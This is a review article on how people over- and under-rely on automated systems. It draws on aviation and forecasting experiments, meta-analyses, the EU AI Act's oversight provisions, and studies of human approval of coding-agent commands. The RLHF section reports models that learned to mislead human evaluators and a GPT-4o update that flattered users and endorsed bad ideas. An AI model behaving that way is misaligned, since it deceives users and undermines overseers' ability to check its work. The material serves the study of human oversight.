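# Who trusts AI too much or too little, and what this means for human review of AI outputs

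## Why people follow machines too readily and also reject them too readily

Human review of AI means that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist looks again at a scan that the software marked as clear, or a benefits officer reads a recommended decision before signing it. Review works as a safeguard only if the reviewer catches the system's mistakes and leaves its correct work alone. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested whether people do this, first with cockpit computers and statistical forecasts and later with machine learning. They have found that some people accept wrong outputs and others reject correct ones.

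### Trust and reliance

Most researchers in this field follow Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attitude from trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves trust, and from behaviour. The behaviour is reliance, meaning what a person does with an output, which may be to accept, change or reject it.

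People's stated trust in AI often doesn't match their behaviour. Everett and colleagues cite people who say they trust a system but don't use it, and people who call AI untrustworthy on moral questions but still shift their judgement towards its advice. A reviewer's stated trust in a system is therefore a weak predictor of what the reviewer will do with its next output.

Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and overtrust is the attitude behind it. A driver who follows a satnav past a "road closed" sign is overrelying on it. Underreliance is rejecting correct outputs, as when the satnav correctly reports a jam ahead and the driver stays on the usual road and gets stuck. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the older terms misuse for overreliance and disuse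 for underreliance, and calibration for matching trust to what the system can do.

Overreliance and underreliance are each easy to avoid alone, but avoiding both at once is hard. A driver can avoid underrelying on a satnav by always obeying it, or avoid overrelying on it by switching it off.

### Following the cockpit computer

Research on overreliance began largely in aviation. Airlines had automated more and more of the flight deck to reduce human error, but psychologists noticed errors that seemed to come from the automation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of these pilots shut it down, compared with a quarter of those who used a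 traditional checklist.

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the available evidence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguished between errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt even though other information contradicts it.

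In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people working with and without an automated aid, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight runs of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol centred on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

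Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on six others. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 41 percent. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, even though instruments they knew to be infallible showed the opposite on the same screen.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with about 84 for the unaided group. The gain came entirely from the 88 events that the aid handled correctly. On the other twelve, by subtraction, the aided students gave between five and six correct responses and the unaided students nearly twelve. Human checking therefore added almost nothing to the aid's own score of 88. A manager who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the arrangement was working.

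Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports a related test in which professional pilots did no better than the students. They flew simulated trips with displays close to those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, almost all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

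Skitka told Aviation Today that people do this for several reasons. They take the route of least mental effort, they slack off when they share a task, even if the teammate is a computer, and they tend to defer to whatever looks like an authority. The student experiment gives some support to the explanation about sharing. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility also followed more of its false instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But Skitka had only 39 people in that analysis and asked them after the session, when some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

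A high opinion of the machine also can't fully explain why the students followed the aid's wrong instructions, because on average they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, but the true figure was 94 percent.

### Not checking, and checking without effect

Commission errors can happen in more than one way, which matters for preventing them. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the cue without consulting readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person follows the cue despite knowing of contrary evidence. They regard the weak form as something like negligence. It resembles complacency, which is checking a system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. They regard the strong form as deference, because the operator treats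 the system as a higher authority than the instruments. Their example of the harm is the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War, whose operators acted on its threat classifications although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The system hit a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

They also don't count an error as automation bias if the operator's workload left no time to verify anything, even if the error looks the same from outside. That distinction seems right, and it helps avoid blaming reviewers' psychology for errors caused by poor staffing.

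The student simulator experiment could not distinguish the weak form from the strong because the experimenters scored people's responses but did not record where they looked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguished the two in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Their participants, 56 engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and most of them had an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on a reading to see it, so the software could record which evidence each person had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

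When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, 18 people accepted it, up to half of those using the aid. Seven of them had not opened all the readings needed to verify the diagnosis. The other eleven accepted it even though they had opened every one of those readings, which plainly contradicted the aid.

Manzey and colleagues doubted that those eleven were cases of strong bias, because of the timing. Participants who caught the false diagnosis slowed down sharply when a reading contradicted it, while those who missed it spent no longer on contradictory readings than on ordinary ones. The researchers called this "looking-but-not-seeing" and ran a second experiment, with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked people what they had seen. They concluded that people can miss a false diagnosis because they check incompletely, check inattentively, or actively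 discount evidence they have understood.

Inattentive checking doesn't fit neatly into the two-way distinction, since the person has looked at the evidence and still doesn't know what it contains. It is also the most troublesome for oversight design, because a system that logs whether reviewers opened the source document would have passed all eleven of those people.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

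Research on automation bias has rarely addressed the opposite failure, rejecting machines too readily. Jovchevski and colleagues found only one exception among the studies that trace the bias to overtrust. The evidence on rejection comes mostly from other researchers, who study judgement and forecasting. They began by asking why expert forecasters kept declining to use simple statistical formulas that had been beating them in comparisons since the 1950s.

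In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing it make a mistake. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They used real applications to predict each student's performance as a percentile within the class. A statistical model built on the same data made its own predictions.

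The experimenters varied what people saw before they chose between their own forecasts and the model's. One group watched the model make forecasts for 15 applicants and learned the true result after each. A second group made its own 15 forecasts with the same feedback, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay on ten more applicants, with a single choice covering all ten. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

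People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better, but they were among the least likely to bet on it. In the first study, not betting on the model cost people an average of 40 cents, compared with expected earnings of $1.78 from betting on it. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

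Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Seeing the model err still pushed them towards the stranger's, so vanity about their own forecasts can't be the only cause. The effect also held when participants ranked US states by airline passengers, a task in which humans made nearly twice as much error as the model.

Seeing both forecasters perform correlated with refusing the model at roughly 0.38 in the first admissions study and roughly 0.15 in the largest airline study, which had 1,036 participants. These correlations are converted from the reported test statistics. Aversion to the model was weaker where its lead was larger, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

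High expectations may partly explain why people are less likely to choose a model after seeing it perform. Before seeing any forecasts, people in the biggest airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it got only six right. Disappointment at its imperfection can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Of these, 63 percent chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55 percent if they had.

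### Preferring advice that carries the word "algorithm"

In this work's control groups, where nobody had seen an error, people chose the model more often than the human. The work therefore does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, though other researchers soon cited it as proof of that. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation*, then test the more basic question of whether people listen more or less to the same advice when they believe an algorithm produced it.

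Their participants, ordinary members of the public for the most part, made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The measure is called weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means they adopted it completely. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds. He actually weighed 164. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it on average, and those who thought it came from other people moved 30 percent. At those averages, someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and to 177 if they thought it came from other people.

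People also relied more on algorithmic than human advice when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (37 percent against 21) and when they guessed whom a stranger would find attractive (38 against 26). The preference held when people could choose between the two. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people pick their adviser, 39 picked the algorithm. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

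Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than from a person, whether or not that weight is correct. Participants preferred the algorithm's advice but still relied on it too little. Averaging one's own guess with a single random stranger's would mean giving the stranger's guess a weight of about 50 percent, and this advice was the average of hundreds of guesses.

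### How both can be true

Much of the conflict comes down to what people were comparing the algorithm with. Logg's participants weighed an algorithm's advice against the same advice from other people. Most of Dietvorst's weighed a model against themselves, and people discount almost anyone's advice in favour of their own opinion. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the appreciation shrank. (It also shrank among professionals who forecast for a living.)

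The studies also differ in whether participants saw the machine make mistakes. Logg's participants received a plausible number and were not told whether it was right. Dietvorst's participants learned the true answer after every forecast, so they could hardly miss that the model was often off. This difference also explains the cockpit results, which otherwise seem incompatible with aversion. Students in the flight simulator had to find the aid's errors themselves by checking the gauges while steering. People turn away from a machine when someone shows them its errors, but they are poor at finding those errors on their own. Manzey and colleagues saw both patterns in one simulator. A failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did, but many participants never noticed the failure.

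Both tendencies are a problem for human review. A reviewer has to find errors that nobody has pointed out, and those are the conditions in which people rely too much on machines. If the reviewer then hears about one bad miss, they may become averse to the machine and start rejecting good outputs. However, none of these experiments used a modern chatbot, and Dietvorst's participants chose one forecaster for all cases, while a reviewer usually decides case by case.

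### What the meta-analyses add

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when people favor AI and when they reject it. They proposed that people consider whether AI is more capable than a human at a task and whether the task requires treating each case as unique. They predicted that people would prefer AI only when they see it as more capable and see no need for personalization.

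The data fit this account. People modestly preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and modestly preferred humans otherwise (d = 0.50, 0.37 to 0.63). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly picked rating of the AI is higher than a randomly picked rating of the human about 58 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Where people preferred humans, the human's rating is higher about 64 percent of the time.

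Several features of the studies shifted the result:

| Circumstance | Direction of the shift |
|---|---|
| The AI is a physical robot and not just software | More appreciation |
| The study measures attitudes and not behaviour | More appreciation |
| Each participant judges only the AI or only the human | More appreciation |
| The country has low unemployment | More appreciation |
| The country has high levels of education or internet use | More aversion |

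Most AI review involves software and depends on how reviewers behave, so the first two rows suggest that reviewers will be less appreciative of AI than a survey about robots would imply. The last two rows describe countries, so their findings may not hold for educated or employed individuals.

The framework also predicts results less reliably than one would expect from its headline numbers. In one robustness check in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the tasks most favourable to AI gave an average of d = 0.20, but the 80 percent prediction interval, the range where most new studies should fall, ran from −0.26 to 0.66. A new study of a task that should produce appreciation could therefore easily find aversion. In other tests in the supplement, neither how analytical a task was nor how emotional it was predicted appreciation in any of the combinations tried. The newest studies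 on the supplement's list date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

A second meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), covers 287 effect sizes and more than 119,000 people. It finds that people are slightly reluctant overall to accept AI as a substitute for humans, and that this reluctance has been decreasing. If the trend has continued, review processes designed mainly for reviewers who resist AI are addressing a shrinking problem.

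Neither meta-analysis shows whether that is good news, because both record whether people prefer or accept AI but not whether the AI was right in the case at hand. It is sensible to prefer a human doctor to a worse machine, so preferring the human counts as algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the algorithm performs at least as well. Likewise, a fall in reluctance could mean that people reject fewer right answers or that they accept more wrong ones.

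Individuals also differ widely from the average. Skitka tabulated how 39 students responded to six false instructions. One student followed none of them and nine followed all six, although they all had the same training, screen and warning about the aid. Somebody hiring reviewers would want to know beforehand how likely an applicant is to follow false instructions, and whether the student who refused all of them would have refused correct ones too.

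## What oversight rules and AI developers assume about human reviewers

Lawmakers and AI developers already use human review as a safeguard, regardless of who the reviewers are. Any rule requiring a person to check an AI system's outputs assumes that the person will suspect when an output is wrong, be able to confirm it, and then act on it.

Each step of a review can fail. Suppose a system recommends refusing a benefits claim because it has treated one month of overtime as regular income. The officer signing the decision must first suspect a mistake, which is hard if the last two hundred recommendations were fine. Then they need the payslips, the time to read them and enough knowledge of the rules to see the error. Finally, they have to overrule the system, which may mean filling in a form, persuading a supervisor or missing a daily target.

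The chance of catching a wrong output is the product of the three steps:

P(caught) = P(suspects) × P(confirms, having suspected) × P(acts, having confirmed)

An officer who succeeds at each of the three steps 80 percent of the time catches only about half of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Complete freedom to overrule the system would raise that to at most 64 percent, because the officer would still fail at the other two steps as often as before.

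Reviewers can also be suspicious of correct outputs. An officer who doubts everything will catch the overtime mistake, but will spend the day rereading payslips or, when there is no time to read them, reject sound recommendations.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on this kind of review. It sets strict duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, asylum and criminal justice. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

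The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it, and stop the system. It must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may accept the output automatically or rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

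For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

Most of these duties help a reviewer confirm a suspicion or act on it. To form the suspicion in the first place, the reviewer must rely largely on understanding the system and being aware of the bias. The article has no corresponding provision on underreliance.

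The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the same dates.

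The regulation also softened a duty already in force, which required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Taken literally, this means they could comply by offering a course even if staff learned little from it. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign competent overseers from 2027.

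### What "awareness" means, and how anyone could prove it was missing

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find nothing in the drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer has much more influence over tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social setting, which also affect the bias. They argue that deployers share the duty because the "competence" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. That reading is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it because Article 26 doesn't mention automation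 bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will only send people a notice about a bias, which is the cheapest way to make them aware of it. They don't think a notice alone satisfies Article 14, which requires oversight to be effective. In their view, the measures have to make biased decisions less likely.

The experiments support them at least this far: Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong, and that didn't stop them from following it. (Whether better warnings do more is a question for the section on training.)

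A provider could also comply by making reviewers doubt everything, for instance by attaching a warning to each output. Reviewers would then reject some correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and possibly the people whose cases they decided. The Act does not address this problem, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as humans make the decisions. If so, that choice is hard to justify to a patient whose doctor has overruled a correct diagnosis.

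Enforcement is harder still. A recruiter who accepts a system's rejection of a strong applicant may have deferred to the system, or may have read the application and agreed. A single decision can rarely show which, because establishing a bias takes a pattern across many decisions. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually cost too much, and no standard test for automation bias exists. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at what the reviewers had been told or how quickly they decided.

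Timing can show that a reviewer spent only four seconds on a file, but someone who spent four minutes may still have failed to take in what they were looking at, as some of Manzey's participants did.

Proving overreliance also requires knowing that the output was wrong, which can be unclear. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The provider has promised that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own measure. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably see nothing wrong. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics and might support either conclusion.

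Some systems are exempt from Article 14's oversight duty. A provider can assess its own system as not high-risk if, among other possible grounds, the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can affect that review too. The exemption therefore relies on the proper human review that Article 14 was supposed to secure.

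They propose that the technical standards still being drafted should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They suggest the best evidence might come from testing each oversight arrangement for bias, but doubt that European legislators would require something so costly of every high-risk system. A test built from cases with known answers would have a big advantage in court, because it supplies many decisions and a right answer for each, both of which a dispute over a single case lacks.

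### Twelve assumptions that fail in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) lists twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions and gives a real case for most of them. Six of the assumptions appear below, sorted by the step at which the review fails.

| Step | Flawed assumption | What happened |
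|---|---|---|
| Suspecting | Automation does not influence human judgement | 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, and their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| Suspecting | The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A symptom checker used in Britain's health service failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks |
| Confirming | Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations with simple explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant |
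| Confirming | Operators know what to do | Police and judges in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for partner violence |
| Acting | Operators have a working way to override | Polish job-centre staff could formally change an algorithm's classification of a job seeker, but some managers discouraged or forbade it |
| Acting | Operators have fitting intentions | Many Australian welfare staff, working to volume targets, passed automated debt notices without proper review |

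Two of the cases are controlled studies. The others are histories in which several things went wrong at once, so they can't show how often each assumption fails or which failure did the most damage. In Poland, for example, the staff also had too much work and too little training.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, offers better evidence on whether reviewers will act. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce discrimination, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers like these could notice a discriminatory output and still let it through because it suited their employer.

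### Whether oversight rules make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies do harm by legitimizing faulty systems. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

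The EDPS raises the same worry and illustrates it with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. IBM relied on oncologists to catch poor recommendations, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. An organisation may also test its software less thoroughly beforehand if it expects a human to check the outputs.

Green's first claim has a lot of experimental support. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done otherwise. Some might have refused a faulty system if they couldn't promise human review, but others might have bought one anyway and run it without human review.

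Defenders of oversight can reply that most of the failures in the EDPS's list come from oversight done badly. The EDPS itself adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish staff lacked agency, and Australian managers had set targets that discouraged careful review. On this view, a competent person with real authority can catch mistakes once such problems are fixed.

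This seems a fair answer if organisations demonstrate that their reviewers have the competence and authority, but many don't. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says that companies required to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person would recognise a bad output or whether anyone has ever overruled the system without losing their manager's goodwill.

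Given evidence of that kind, the two sides are closer than they first appear. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. But the defenders still face a problem, because the four conditions mostly concern confirming and acting, and a reviewer can meet all of them without ever becoming suspicious. Companies that build AI have run into this problem in their own products.

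### When human ratings train the model

AI developers depend on human judgement even before a system has users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

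P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Raters are expected to prefer A half the time when the scores are equal, and about 73 percent of the time when A scores one point higher. The developers then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher scores.

Errors that raters miss do more damage here than in ordinary review. A benefits officer who overlooks a mistake harms one claimant, but if raters regularly prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model scores that kind highly, and training makes the main model produce more of it.

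*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made people more likely to believe models without making the models better at the tasks, even though nobody had set out to train them to mislead. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right was 24 percentage points higher on questions about a long text and 18 points higher on programming problems.

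Those models were small even for 2024, and people with an hour per answer might have done much better. The study is out of date as a measurement of current systems, but OpenAI encountered the same mechanism in April 2025, when it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

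Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had rightly felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test that measured flattery, so they couldn't confirm their suspicion. The other test results looked good, and OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns.

Developers have since shifted much of their training to tasks that software can mark, such as mathematics and code, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in 2025. This leaves human raters to judge the answers that are harder to check, such as advice.

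### When people approve an agent's actions

People also review AI while it works. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and some of those commands could delete data or publish something private. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a bounded area and needs the user's approval to do anything outside it. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. An optional mode now approves certain kinds of requests automatically.

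Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are approving commands reflexively, though Anthropic suggests that many are. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands. A reviewer who approved 97 percent would reject about 30 in every thousand, at least 29 of them harmless, and might still approve the dangerous one.

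Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once per session, the experimenters replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. A classifier model that judges each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers had refused.

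These testers could see the command and had the power to refuse it, which is what defenders of oversight ask for. Some may not have understood what the command would do, but falling attention explains more easily than ignorance why the catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with.

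The results also call for caution because Anthropic published them to support a change to its product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The company doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053, so the comparison shows that the classifier overrelies less than people do, but not how much useful work it stops.

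Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. These users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing each command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and most of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

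Experience seems to make people more willing to let an AI agent act without approval. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent by around the 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be monitoring the work instead of approving each action in advance. That could be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption could come too late if the action can't be undone.

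In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. The agent still goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Reviewers will therefore see fewer but harder requests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983, writing that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Reviewers might pay more attention to requests that are rarer. It is mildly encouraging that users reject 39 percent of plans in the same product where they approve nearly every command. However, someone who rejects a plan may want something different rather than have spotted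 a mistake.

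## How to measure whether a reviewer relies on AI too much or too little

Approval rates, like the 97 percent for Claude Code's permission prompts, don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately, because they don't record which outputs were wrong. Researchers have more often asked people how much they trust the system. That takes only a few minutes, but the answers poorly predict what people do with its outputs.

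### What trust questionnaires ask

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists 30 ways of measuring trust, 16 of which rely on self-report. The most cited questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), in which people rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Even more often, researchers write their own, usually a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Few of them validate it first, which makes their results hard to compare.

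The checklist mixes different kinds of statement. "I am confident in the system" expresses an attitude, "The system is reliable" is a judgement about performance, and "The system has integrity" is closer to a moral judgement. Everett and colleagues find the same mixture in many other scales. They doubt that anyone can or should fully separate trust from judgements of performance, because those judgements are part of what people mean by trust.

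Trust scores may be fine for studying public opinion, but they don't measure how much a reviewer checks. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time. Two reviewers could both strongly agree that it is reliable, and both would be correct. Their trust scores would be the same even if one opened every source document and the other opened none.

Kohn and colleagues report evidence that the checklist is also less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers. It treats distrust as the opposite of trust, although some studies suggest that people can hold both at once. For example, a benefits officer might trust a system on ordinary claims and distrust it on unusual ones.

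A newer scale has only three items, including "The AI assistant is reliable". *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on this scale change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, and that they predict whether people intend to rely on it. However, these intentions are also self-reported. The scale's internal consistency is 0.97 out of a possible 1, which shows only that people answer the three items almost identically.

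Researchers don't agree on what trust scales should measure. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found widely differing definitions of trust, some based on a reasoned judgement of competence and others on an emotional bond.

### When ratings and behaviour diverge

Researchers have long confused trust with reliance. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes two 1994 papers that used "trust calibration" differently. Bauhs and Cooke meant the match between people's reliance and the system's reliability, while Lee and Moray meant the match between people's trust and the system's capability. Bauhs and Cooke had also found a gap between trust and reliance. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability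 but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Later research has found the same gap. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. The link was weak, since people one standard deviation higher in that kind of trust were about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in reliance (standardised coefficient 0.21).

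Sometimes how much people rely on a system tracks its quality better than their trust ratings do. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the system became more reliable during the session for one group and less reliable for another. People relied more on the improving system and less on the worsening one, but their trust ratings didn't change, so the ratings alone wouldn't have shown that people had noticed.

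People can also suspect that an adviser is bad and still rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback relied on good and bad advisers alike, yet their ratings partly reflected which advisers were better. This was true only when they had a conversation with the adviser, not when they received a bare hint. A questionnaire would have made these participants look like better reviewers than they were.

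People can also distrust AI in general yet use it constantly. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that the AI invented facts, reasoned shallowly and was weak at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because of the social barriers to asking a person.

One explanation is that reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust. Lee and Moray asked operators about both, and proposed that people hand a task to the machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do the task. A reviewer with little trust in a system may therefore still defer to it if they have even less confidence in themselves. People also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues,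 2025).

Behaviour is therefore also an imperfect measure of trust. This hardly matters for oversight, because an accepted error does the same harm whether the reviewer trusted the system or was in a hurry, but the cause matters when fixing the problem.

### Counting reviewers' decisions

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight underreliance. These are the main measures, with the formulas for overreliance and underreliance in their simplest form:

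| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | Whether the advice was right; it also needs numerical answers |
| Switching rate | Times the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ times they first disagreed with it | Whether switching was right |
| Overreliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | Right outputs rejected |
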